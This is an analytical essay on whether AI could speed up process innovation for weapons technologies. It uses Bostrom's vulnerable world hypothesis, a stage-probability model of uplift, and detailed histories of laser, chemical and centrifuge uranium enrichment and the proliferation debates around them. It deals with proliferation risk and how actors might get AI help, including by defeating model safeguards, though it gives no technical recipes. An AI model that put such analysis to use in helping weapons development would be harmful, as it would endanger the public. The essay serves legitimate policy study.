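# Could AI-driven process innovation remove the natural bottlenecks on dangerous technologies?

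## Natural obstacles, and how a better method differs from better information

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons can kill very large numbers of people, yet few states and hardly any private groups have acquired the most destructive of them. Treaties, inspections and the fear of retaliation explain part of this, and the difficulty of making the weapons explains another part. A bottleneck is a difficulty that limits how many actors can complete a project, however many want to.

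Artificial intelligence (AI) could loosen a bottleneck by giving more people access to what experts already know, or by helping someone find a better way to make a dangerous technology. The second is process innovation, which differs from both inventing a new product and spreading a known method. Testing whether a chatbot can explain established science gives little evidence about process innovation, but people debating AI and weapons often confuse the spread of existing knowledge with the discovery of better methods.

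### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example starts with the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933. Later work showed that a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that people could instead have made one by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

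Szilard then has no good option. He cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the expelled students will try to guess why, and scientists abroad will make the discovery anyway. Confiscating the materials fails too, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In the milder of Bostrom's two endings, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance. In the other, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb. In reality, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group does. Bostrom gives treaties some of the credit for this, but he also writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

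The hypothesis in the paper's title is that the urn contains a black ball, meaning that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless societies build far stronger policing and global governance than they have now. Bostrom doesn't claim that this is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Whoever is right, the thought experiment illustrates a narrower point, which is that the treaties depended on bombs being difficult to make, and nobody chose that difficulty.

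The difficulty was not obvious beforehand either, as the physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Physicists in the 1930s could not rule out that some other physical or chemical process would make the work easy. Experts also underestimated what nuclear reactions could do. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen recalls in *Which Future?* (2026) that the designers of the 1954 American test Castle Bravo expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because a reaction they had discounted took place.

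Nielsen also sketches a planet where nobody suspects that fire is possible. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary flames, and its sand consists of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants could become scientifically advanced without ever seeing anything burn. Once they understood the chemistry, they might be able to set the sand alight across the planet with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, so the example illustrates a logical possibility and is not evidence about Earth.

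Nielsen argues that a process this easy could exist without ever having happened by accident. The number of ways to arrange matter is so large that billions of years of random mixing have produced a negligible fraction of them, whereas a person who understands the system can go straight to the unusual arrangement. This seems right, but the argument is weaker where people have already searched on purpose. Governments and companies have spent decades looking for cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and their record is better evidence of whether an easy method exists than the absence of accidents, though it covers only the ideas that somebody had and could afford to test.

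### Why enrichment is the standard example

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope useful in weapons and in most reactor fuel, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. As isotopes of the same element, the two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, and their masses differ by little more than one per cent. A single separating step therefore usually changes the mixture very little, and enrichment requires an industrial plant that repeats the step many times.

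The same fact sheet describes collecting enough fissile material, the material that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, as the most difficult step for a would-be nuclear power. *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls it the most significant technical hurdle. Both are teaching materials that report a consensus without arguing for it. Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, provides evidence for it. According to *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), about 80 per cent of the money went on producing fissile material. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, took 63 per cent of the total, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs and dominates popular accounts, took 4 per cent.

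Spending is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and a rushed wartime programme that tried several production methods at once probably spent more on plant than a patient one would have. The rest of Wellerstein's case does not depend on the spending shares. Physicists in many countries already knew the basic science before 1945, which is why the American government could publish so much of it. The official accounts left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering know-how. He argues that Germany's scientists were not very far behind in understanding, but Germany never came close to an industrial programme. The Soviet case fits this argument. Spies gave Moscow a great deal of information, which Bostrom, following the historian David Holloway, estimates saved a year or two, but the Soviet Union still had to build the plants.

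The isotopes are nearly identical, and no discovery will change that. But the size, cost and skill that enrichment demands also depend on the best method anyone has found for separating them. Nielsen makes a related point that, at ordinary electricity prices, the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000, so the energy itself cannot be what made the first bombs so expensive. Because a bomb releases energy that was already in the nuclei, this comparison doesn't show how cheap separation could become, but it does show that a huge price need not reflect a huge physical minimum.

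Bostrom argues that any technology that produced weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller industrial footprint would weaken important barriers to proliferation, the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to new states or groups. He would therefore discourage research on laser enrichment, and he thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power would be poor compensation for the added risk.

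### Kinds of bottleneck, kinds of knowledge, kinds of help

A natural bottleneck comes from physics, chemistry, biology or the limits of human skill. An imposed bottleneck is one people create on purpose, such as an export control, an inspection or a secrecy rule. Nuclear specialists have long used a similar division. *Updating and Enhancing the INPRO Proliferation Resistance Methodology for Better Sustainability Assessments* (Scherer, Ardhammar and colleagues, 2023) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's method for assessing nuclear energy systems. The method distinguishes intrinsic features, meaning technical characteristics that make material or facilities hard to misuse, from extrinsic measures such as treaties, supply agreements and safeguards (international inspection and accounting meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons). Under this method, both are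 essential and neither is sufficient alone.

The match is close but not exact, because an engineer may deliberately choose an intrinsic feature to make misuse harder. The two kinds of bottleneck also depend on each other. A large plant that uses a lot of power and relies on a few suppliers is easier to inspect. A method that shrank the plant would weaken a natural bottleneck and some of the imposed ones, even if no rule were repealed.

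A bottleneck is fragile to insight if a better idea or better engineering could remove it. Some natural bottlenecks may be fragile in this sense and others not, and we can seldom tell which from how formidable they are today.

Explicit knowledge is what people can share as text, drawings or code. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice or from a teacher and find hard to put into words. Historians of weapons programmes have emphasised its importance. Scale-up, the move from a laboratory result to reliable production in quantity, usually requires both.

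AI might supply three different things to someone attempting a hard project.

The simplest help AI can give is with known information, which it can find, translate and combine from scattered sources. Sceptics used to object that a search engine could turn up the same material. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers that a reasonable objection to early systems but a weaker one now, since combining the published literature well is much of what an outstanding scientist does. Even perfect access to the literature, though, gives a user only the methods already in it.

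Coaching in a skill goes further because it can convey some tacit knowledge. An assistant that answers questions during the work and suggests why an attempt failed can replace part of an apprenticeship. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, an overview from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a test of practical virology on which several AI models outscored human virologists. But a model that can answer questions about laboratory work can't necessarily get a beginner through it. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with AI than without it. Coaching can at best bring a novice up to the level of an existing expert.

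A new method has no such ceiling, since it changes what the expert can do. 80,000 Hours expects that future systems may produce "genuine discoveries on demand". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes three barriers that could limit this. Some discoveries are so intellectually hard that even a very capable system might not think of them. Others need resources. Ingenuity improved the detectors used to find the Higgs boson, for example, but it could not remove the need for a very large accelerator. Others need experiments because the subject depends on accidents of history. Medicine depends on how human bodies happened to evolve, so reasoning cannot replace observation. Nielsen expects AI to do best where an accurate theory already exists, because thought and simulation can then go a long way with little experiment.

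The argument has a gap that its author acknowledges. Even if an easy route to a catastrophic technology exists, it doesn't follow that AI could find it. Nobody can safely close this gap with an example, because a convincing description of such a route would itself create the danger. Public evidence therefore has to be indirect, drawn from past programmes, harmless trials and civilian industries.

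### Lone actors, organised groups and states

How much the same help matters depends on who receives it. A lone actor has little money, no colleagues to learn from and probably few chances to try again. An organised group can divide the work, raise funds and recruit specialists, although each recruit could expose the plan. A state has laboratories, industry, legal cover and years to work, but it also faces imposed bottlenecks, such as export controls and inspections, that other states designed with it in mind.

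The official American assessment of nuclear terrorism, the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), identifies acquiring enough fissile material as the most significant barrier for non-state actors, ahead of expertise. If that is right, better information brings a group with no material hardly any closer to a weapon. Scherer and colleagues list four requirements for a state to succeed: sufficient nuclear material, access to technology, specialised knowledge and skills, and time. A state that already employs good engineers gains little from expert advice, but it might gain a great deal from a method that reduced the time or the size of the plant required.

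Powerful actors are also likely to get new methods first. 80,000 Hours thinks large companies and governments will probably control the AI systems able to create new weapons, though it allows that others might steal such a system, defeat its safeguards or use one that its developer had released openly. But once someone has found a method and written it down, it becomes known information, and a group that could never have discovered it may be able to copy it if the remaining work is within its means.

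How much this matters depends on the damage a single success can do. Bostrom imagines "moderately easy nukes", which take five semi-skilled people a year to build one bulky device. Most cities would probably survive in that world, though a rich terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous. If the same team could spend that year making a biological agent that could kill billions from one release, civilisation would probably not last long, because one success anywhere would be enough to end it. Nielsen therefore prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, and to whom. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He argues that in 2026 bioengineering plausibly lets smaller actors cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

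### A chain of stages

A small piece of arithmetic shows why it matters where help arrives. Suppose a project has five stages and succeeds only if every stage does. Write p₁ for the chance of completing the first stage, p₂ for the chance of completing the second given success at the first, and so on. The chance of completing the project is then the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

The numbers below are inventions, and the stages correspond to no real project.

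| Stage | Starting chance | Fourth stage made certain | Chance of failure halved at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Whole project | 0.0081 | 0.0405 | about 0.22 |

At the start, fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A breakthrough that makes the fourth stage certain multiplies the overall probability of success by five, to 0.0405, or about one in twenty-five. In general, making a stage with success probability p certain multiplies the overall probability by 1/p, so perfecting the first stage would raise it by only 11 per cent, while perfecting the fifth would multiply it by ten. After the breakthrough at the fourth stage, only progress at the other four can raise the overall probability further.

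A general-purpose helper that halves the chance of failure at every stage does much better, raising the overall chance of success to about 28 times its starting value, although it makes no stage certain. This is the arithmetical case for worrying more about broad competence than about one brilliant discovery, but it depends heavily on the hardest stages. The gains at the five stages are factors of roughly 1.06, 1.06, 1.5, 3 and 5.5, and the last two account for most of the total. If the helper is useless at the fifth stage and halves failure at the other four, the overall chance of success is 0.0406, practically the same as with the single breakthrough. If it is useless at both the fourth and the fifth, the improvement is less than twofold. An adviser that works through text might well be useless at the hard stages if they require practised manual skill or a working factory.

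Halving failure is a generous assumption, too. At a stage where nine attempts in ten fail, it would make more than half succeed. A helper that raised each of the five chances by a tenth of its value would multiply the overall chance of success by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. However, the two kinds of help can be combined. If the fourth stage were certain and failure were halved at the rest, the overall chance of success would be about 0.37.

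The model fails in several ways, most importantly when attempts are repeated. With a hundred independent groups, each at the starting chance of 0.0081, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 56 per cent. This is why Bostrom cares so much about the number of people able to try. A single actor can also repeat a failed stage, in which case low odds lead to delay and expense. If each try costs the same and tries are independent, a stage with chance p takes 1/p tries on average, and the averages for the stages add up instead of multiplying. The five stages take about 19 tries. The breakthrough brings that down to 15, and the general helper to 7. The general helper's advantage is therefore 28 times for someone with one attempt but less than three times for someone who can keep trying, which is closer to the position of a state. Each failure still uses money and gives inspectors or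 police another chance to notice.

Stages may also not be independent. If half of all groups complete each of two stages, multiplying the averages implies that a quarter complete both, which is correct if the outcomes are independent. If the same capable half succeeds at both stages, the true figure is a half, twice the estimate. Help at one stage can also change the odds at another. A new method at the fourth stage may produce something that makes the fifth easier, or it may need skills and equipment that nobody yet has, in which case part of the difficulty shifts to acquiring them.

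An actor who can buy, steal or borrow the product of a stage doesn't need to master that stage, so the relevant probability is that of getting past it by any route. If two independent routes each have a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.36. A new method adds another route, which matters a great deal to an actor who had no other but hardly at all to one who already had a good supplier.

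## Laser enrichment from first result to commercial licence

Scientists have been trying to enrich uranium with lasers for more than fifty years. Uranium's two main isotopes absorb very slightly different colours of light, so a precisely tuned laser can act on one and leave the other almost unaffected, which makes them easier to separate. *Uranium Enrichment by Laser Achieved*, in *Science News* (1974), reported a first result from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California. On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, approved a commercial plant at Paducah, Kentucky, which has not been built yet.

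The fifty-two years from first result to licence are a rough measure of how long an insight takes to become a working process. They cover two different laser processes, and developers stopped several times because they did not expect to make a profit. Profit would matter less to a government that wanted a weapon.

### The Livermore programme

The American programme lasted 27 years and cost more than $2 billion before it ended in 1999, according to the nuclear-policy analyst James Acton in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. The oil company Exxon also worked on laser enrichment but stopped in 1981, according to a National Academies review of the field.

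Hopes for lasers shaped American policy long before anyone could use them to enrich uranium in quantity. In 1982 the Department of Energy wanted to build a large plant of gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes by mass, arguing that the United States would otherwise price itself out of the enrichment market. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the plant would make economic sense only if demand for nuclear power suddenly rose or the department's more advanced methods failed, and that in either case there would still be time to build new capacity. In 1985 the department chose lasers over an advanced centrifuge, but no laser plant followed. The expectation of a better method had helped keep the country from investing in centrifuges, which foreign producers continued to install and improve.

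By 1990 the department was planning a commercial laser plant, on a licensing schedule that NRC staff considered overly ambitious. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1991) reviewed the plan and is a useful forecast to revisit, because it treated whether the process would work and whether anyone would have good reason to build a plant as separate questions.

GAO reported that independent experts expected the Livermore demonstration to succeed but were much less sure about the rest of the programme. Technical issues were still open, so the demonstration would not yield enough cost information for a full evaluation by the end of 1992. The department would also not have shown by then how a laser plant would fit in with the rest of the nuclear fuel industry. Licensing and site preparation would delay construction until after 1993. The department needed a new market study, and it had dropped a plan to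 draw on private companies' experience. In testimony that April, GAO had also advised running the process on full-scale equipment before building a plant.

The auditors' doubts proved better founded than the experts' confidence. Construction never began, and the cost and the market, which GAO had called unsettled, were major factors in the decision to stop. The experts were partly right, since the laboratory completed a pilot plant in 1997, but tests were still revealing problems two years later. Even GAO was too optimistic about timing. It warned of a delay beyond 1993, but nothing in its findings suggested that there would still be no plant 35 years later.

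GAO later reported that the department had not followed its advice to update the demonstration plan and carry out a market study, because the Energy Policy Act of 1992 transferred the technology to a new government corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC). GAO had suggested such a transfer, reasoning that a corporation would have to attract private investors and would therefore decide on commercial grounds. The reorganisation took time, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Livermore work was on standby for two years until USEC approved further development in July 1994.

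The government sold USEC to private shareholders in 1998, and in June 1999 the company's board suspended the programme. USEC (1999) told investors that recent tests had revealed problems that would take at least another year to solve and would raise the cost of a plant above the earlier estimate of $2.5 billion. Even with the problems solved, the trend in enrichment prices made the likely return too low for the risk. According to Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS* (1999), the decision put about 500 jobs at risk, 200 at the laboratory and the rest at its contractors.

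### What the programme cost

Published totals for the Livermore programme run from $1.7 billion to over $2 billion. Most of the gap probably comes from whose spending each writer counted. The lower figure, usually given as "more than $1.7 billion", covers only the Department of Energy's spending. USEC said in 1999 that it had spent about $100 million since its privatisation, which brings the sum to at least $1.8 billion. USEC also paid for development between 1994 and 1998, while the government still owned it, and that money may not be included in either figure. Acton's total covers the whole domestic laser effort, so it may include work done outside Livermore.

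No published breakdown settles the matter, and the totals add dollars from different years without adjusting for inflation. About $2 billion is a fair summary of the research spending. Spread evenly over 27 years, that is some $75 million a year, which is the budget of a steady research programme, far from the wartime rush at Oak Ridge. A government in a hurry might therefore have moved faster.

The $2.5 billion in USEC's statement was the expected cost of building a plant, as is the $1.76 billion now quoted for Paducah. Both figures often appear in the same discussions and are easily mistaken for research totals, but neither includes the decades of earlier research or measures worldwide spending on the method. When the NRC issued its earlier licence in 2012, Michael Goldsworthy, head of the Australian company Silex Systems, spoke in *NRC Licenses Laser Enrichment Facility* (2012) of more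 than 40 years of international research and billions of dollars from governments and companies.

### Silex and the plant nobody built

USEC kept pursuing lasers after 1999. It already held exclusive rights to explore a different laser process, Silex, which Goldsworthy and Horst Struve had invented in Sydney in the 1990s. A treaty signed in 2000 allowed the United States and Australia to develop it together. According to Global Laser Enrichment's *The Evolution of Laser Enrichment and Formation of GLE*, Silex became the only privately owned technology classified under US law. But in 2003 USEC decided that Silex was also too expensive to commercialise and turned to the centrifuge, after which, according to Acton, Silex seemed to have no future.

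General Electric bought the rights to the process in 2006, attracting little notice even in the nuclear industry. The following year it merged its nuclear business with Hitachi's and formed Global Laser Enrichment to develop the process. The new company applied in June 2009 for permission to build a full-scale plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, and received it in September 2012. Power Magazine's *GE-Hitachi's Global Laser Enrichment Plant Gets NRC OK, Other Projects Falter* gave 2020 as the date by which the plant should be operating. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy (2012) was more guarded and noted that it had not yet decided whether to commercialise the technology. It did not complete the first phase of its tests until 2013.

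Global Laser Enrichment never decided to build the plant, and blames a downturn in the nuclear fuel market and a worldwide surplus of enrichment capacity. In April 2016 General Electric and Hitachi announced that they wanted to leave the venture, which the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing* attributes to changed business priorities and difficult market conditions. Silex Systems then abandoned a first attempt to take majority control. In December 2020 the NRC's page still described the company as shutting down its operations. Silex and Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, completed their purchase in early 2021 and now own 51 and 49 per cent respectively.

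The Wilmington licence ended that January at the company's request. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* on the termination describes a site that had no buildings and had never received uranium.

In November 2016, during the bad years, the Department of Energy kept the project alive by agreeing to sell the company, over 40 years, about 300,000 tonnes of depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment. This material still contains some uranium-235, but centrifuges cannot recover it economically, according to *SILEX*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The deal therefore gave laser enrichment a possible first use in which it would not have to compete with centrifuges. Testing continued at Wilmington, where the company moved from bench-scale equipment to an industrial-size separator, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*. In September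 2025 the company announced that it had completed a large-scale demonstration.

### The licence of November 2026

The company had submitted its application for Paducah in June 2025. The NRC issued the licence 16 months after formally accepting the application, while the Wilmington licence had taken 39 months from application. The new licence allows up to 6 million separative work units a year, the same as the Wilmington licence. A separative work unit measures the effort of separating isotopes. American reactor operators bought 12.7 million units in 2025, according to *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026).

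The NRC (2026) announced Paducah as the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant, although World Nuclear News' *Laser enrichment one step closer as licence issued* (2012) had described the Wilmington licence as the first for a full-scale laser facility. Both descriptions are correct, because the Wilmington plant was licensed but never built, and no commercial laser enrichment plant has opened yet. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026), the company says Paducah should be the first of its kind at commercial scale if the technology is commercialised.

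Several steps remain before that condition is met. The owners have not made a final investment decision on the project, which Mercer puts at $1.76 billion. They must then build the plant under the licence's conditions and continuing NRC inspection, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026). US law requires a further inspection before operations begin. The enrichment process itself is also still being developed. Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a nine-level readiness scale, where level 9 means proven in actual use. Global Laser Enrichment has validated level 6, roughly a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions, and is working on level 7. Its chief executive still names scale-up among the company's priorities.

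The company has nevertheless started preparing the site and has a long-term sales agreement with Cameco. Because Cameco owns 49 per cent of the company, the agreement is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with an outsider would be. The company aims to begin commercial production in 2030, but this date is best read as an aspiration, since the industry press had expected the Wilmington plant to be running by 2020.

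### Why it has taken so long

The reasons developers and regulators gave for each setback fall under four headings. A dash in the table means the public accounts give no reason of that kind.

| Setback | Engineering | Projected cost | Price of enrichment | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEC suspends the Livermore process, 1999 | Problems needing at least another year | Plant would exceed $2.5 billion | Trend too weak to justify the risk | Centrifuges among the alternatives under study |
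| USEC drops Silex, 2003 | – | Too expensive to commercialise | – | USEC turns to centrifuges |
| Wilmington plant shelved, after 2012 | – | – | Downturn in the fuel market | Surplus capacity worldwide |
| General Electric and Hitachi seek to leave, 2016 | – | – | Difficult market conditions | – |

Engineering appears only once as a stated reason, while cost or the market appears every time. This probably understates how much engineering mattered. A company with a technology to sell would rather blame the market than its own process, and the cost of a plant depends largely on how well the process works. If the Livermore equipment had performed better, it might have been viable at 1999 prices.

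Price and competition are also hard to separate. Centrifuges already dominated the world market when USEC turned to them, and a new method had to promise enough improvement to justify building an untried plant. Acton points out that the most expensive supplier sets the price of enrichment, so a cheaper producer can keep the difference as profit. In theory that is a strong incentive to innovate, but investors had to believe a cost estimate for a plant that nobody had built. GAO had already noticed in 1991 that the estimate was missing.

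The market for enrichment has since improved. Waivers that allow imports of Russian uranium end on 1 January 2028, two years before Paducah is due to open, and the American government is now paying to expand domestic enrichment. Politics and the 2025 demonstration therefore both helped revive Silex, but the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

The history suggests that AI could speed up process innovation only in limited ways. Better design and simulation tools might have solved the problems of 1999 sooner or made the plant cheaper. They would have done little about a glut of enrichment capacity, two years of standby during a reorganisation, or the nearly five years that General Electric and Hitachi took to hand over their stake. Even if someone had thought of Silex in 1974, it would still have needed testing, financing and construction. However, a large enough improvement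 could have changed the commercial decisions, because each depended on the new method's cost relative to the price the market would pay.

A government seeking a weapon could ignore prices and rival suppliers, so the commercial record is a poor guide to how long such a government would need to develop laser enrichment. It would still have to make the process work, without the open market in equipment and expertise available to a licensed company.

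### The dispute over proliferation

People have argued about laser enrichment and weapons for almost as long as the technology has existed. *Physics Today*'s *Laser enrichment process called proliferation resistant* (1979) reported a claim opposite to that of today's critics, who worry that laser enrichment could help nuclear weapons spread. The modern dispute began when General Electric and Hitachi applied for the Wilmington licence.

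The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Don't Dive Headfirst into Laser Isotope Separation* (2009) warned that laser plants would be smaller and use less energy than existing ones, making a secret plant harder for international inspectors to detect. It also warned that if an American company made money from laser enrichment, other countries would have a reason to copy it, through legal trade or smuggling. A profitable plant would show them that the process works, even if the company kept every detail secret.

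Slakey and Cohen, a physicist and an economist, argued that the economic benefits to the public would not outweigh the proliferation risk. Acton's figures support their claim about the benefits. Enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5 per cent of the cost of electricity, and since the most expensive supplier sets the price, most of any saving would go to the plant's owner. Their argument is weaker in 2026 than it was then, because the main case for Paducah is now security of supply, which a comparison of electricity bills leaves out.

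Later critics are more careful about who would gain. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* argues that the technology would lower the barrier for a motivated state, but that a secret programme would still be difficult and need highly specialised expertise. CSIS considers the obstacles prohibitive for terrorist groups and is concerned instead about countries with advanced industries.

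Much of the critics' case relies on claims that laser plants will be smaller, cost less and use less power. These claims come largely from the companies promoting the plants, and CSIS notes that independent verification is limited. The critics' case will be stronger if Paducah performs as advertised, but if it is large and expensive, the method will be less worrying as well as less profitable. How easily inspectors could find a secret plant is a separate question that depends on models of detection as well as on the plant.

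The best-known reply came from Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, in the Hudson Institute's *From Rags to Enriches*, written while the first application was pending. Ford doubted that refusing the application would achieve much, though he took no position on whether the NRC should approve the plant or whether inspectors could detect others like it. He argued that countries decide whether to pursue a technology by its value to them, and that some had pursued lasers long before General Electric became interested. Iran had admitted to international inspectors in 2003 and 2004 that it had enriched small quantities of uranium in secret laser experiments.

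Ford also thought that critics overrated commercial efficiency, because a weapons programme does not have to produce its material as cheaply as a fuel company does. South Africa made the material for its small arsenal by a notably inefficient method. On this view, news that lasers had become profitable would excite fuel companies much more than it would help a government that wanted a bomb. The argument is persuasive on cost, but it overlooks the fact that an inefficient plant is usually larger and easier to detect.

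Ford took the signal more seriously. He wrote that intelligence officers speak of a "fact of" compromise when an adversary learns only that something is possible, and so no longer has to fear wasting money on a dead end. He accepted that Silex was such a disclosure and would probably renew interest in lasers. But General Electric and Hitachi had already announced their success, and newspapers around the world had repeated it, so refusing the licence would not undo the disclosure.

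Events since then have weakened that last step. The announcement showed only that a company believed it had an efficient process. The company then obtained its licence, declined to build and sought to exit, which is unlikely to have encouraged imitators. A plant selling fuel at a profit in the 2030s would be far better evidence that the method works, so the critics' main worry, much of the signal to imitators, has yet to materialise. Iran's experiments are consistent with this. They show that a state may try lasers before anyone has proved them profitable, but the amounts Iran admitted to were small, and by then it also had a centrifuge programme.

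### Who was supposed to weigh the risk

A government study might have settled some of this, but in Acton's account no part of the American government carried one out before the NRC issued the 2012 licence. The NRC held that its only responsibility for proliferation was to check how the company protected classified information, and that everything else belonged to the executive branch, which ignored the issue. A few members of Congress took an interest, but Congress as a whole did not. When Australia agreed to transfer the technology, officials had assessed the transfer itself but not what might follow if the process became a commercial success. Among those with detailed knowledge of Silex, only the applicant examined the wider question. Its unpublished assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of biographies of the people who wrote it.

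The law did not clearly prevent the NRC from requiring a proliferation assessment from applicants. In March 2012 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, concluded that the NRC could reasonably claim that authority. Cohen made the same point in UCI News' *Laser-based uranium enrichment risky*. The American Physical Society petitioned the NRC to require the assessment for all new enrichment plants and for plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. The NRC rejected the petition in June 2013. It did not deny that new technologies might carry risks, but held that the president or Congress should consider them.

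Acton accepts that an assessment would not have produced an easy answer, because part of the evidence was classified and part of the question was a political judgement about how other countries would behave. A British judge who led a public inquiry in 1977 concluded that a new plant for separating plutonium would help to prevent proliferation, because foreign customers would not need plants of their own. Japan, the most important customer, built one anyway, in line with its stated policy. Still, Acton finds a precedent in radiation safety, where European Union countries must justify each new type of practice that exposes people to radiation by weighing its benefits against the harm to health before they approve it. He suggests applying the same test with proliferation in place of health. When he wrote in 2016, he knew of no country with a formal procedure of this kind for domestic licences.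 After the 2025 demonstration, CSIS was still calling for a comprehensive public assessment of laser enrichment, and complained that much of the debate relied on analyses of earlier laser experiments.

Deciding who should assess a new method also raises the question of what a country can do with the assessment. Acton describes three strategies that advanced nuclear states have used.

- *Develop and deny* means building a technology and refusing to share it. The United States treated all nuclear technology this way from 1946 to 1954.
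- *Develop and disseminate* means selling it under conditions such as inspections, as the United States has done with its standard type of power reactor since the 1950s.
- *Desist and discourage* means holding back from a technology and urging others to do the same. The United States has followed this course for most of the time since 1976 with the separation of plutonium from used fuel.

He calls these ideal types, and real policies do not fit them exactly. The United States, for instance, still does basic research on plutonium separation, and countries that generally refuse to sell enrichment technology have made exceptions for favoured customers.

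American policy on Silex most resembles develop and deny, since the government has classified the process while licensing a company to use it. The strategy depends on keeping the secret for decades, and enrichment secrets have leaked before. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all run centrifuges derived from stolen European technology. Secrecy also doesn't stop a country from working out a laser process for itself, which AI could make more likely if it proves good at this kind of engineering.

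Bostrom's wish to discourage research on laser enrichment falls under "desist and discourage". This approach avoids both the leak and the signal, but one country's restraint achieves little unless others share it. Silex was an Australian invention, and Acton asks whether its owners would have taken it to another country if the United States had refused the licence, and whether Washington could have stopped them. Restraint is also easiest before a company has spent heavily and a government has come to depend on the result. In 2003, when USEC had withdrawn and no other buyer had appeared, the United States would have given up very little by holding back. By 2026 the US government was helping to fund the project and counting on it to reduce imports from Russia.

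## Chemical enrichment and the gas centrifuge: one process that stalled and one that spread

Laser enrichment has no commercial plant, so its effect on the spread of weapons can only be forecast. Two other ways of enriching uranium have longer records. Chemical enrichment relies on the tiny difference in how uranium's two main isotopes behave in chemical reactions. France and Japan both developed it, and supporters recommended it as hard to misuse, but nobody has used it commercially. The gas centrifuge became the industry's standard method and made enrichment possible for countries that could never have built a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge.

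### Chemical enrichment in France and Japan

Specialists had long thought chemical enrichment unrealistic, but they reconsidered it after researchers in France and Japan reported large improvements, according to *Uranium enrichment by chemical exchange process ACEP process*. The article introduces the Japanese version, from the chemical company Asahi, and outlines a concept for an enrichment plant. It presents the method as suited to the needs of the time, including resistance to proliferation.

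The French state funded enrichment research through the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), its public body for nuclear research. At its Pierrelatte site, the CEA worked on gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge, the chemical method and later lasers. According to Energethique's *Article 54 Enrichissement Uranium*, it tested these methods in pilot units of industrial size, so chemical enrichment got well beyond the laboratory.

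Both governments put their main effort into other methods. In 1969 Japan began a three-year study to choose between the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion. According to *Uranium Enrichment in Japan*, its atomic energy commission chose the centrifuge in 1972 and made it a national project, and a pilot plant was in full operation by 1982. Asahi's process therefore had to compete with a method the state had already adopted. France stopped work on centrifuges in 1979. At the end of 1983 it gave priority to a group of newer methods, although the chemical process had some advantages. By 1985 it had settled on lasers.

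Both decisions favoured methods that looked more promising than chemical enrichment, without finding that chemical enrichment could not work. Such judgements can be wrong. The CEA had tested all four methods but did not foresee which one France would end up using. France never built a commercial laser plant, and from 2010 it replaced its old diffusion plant with centrifuges, the method it had dropped three decades earlier.

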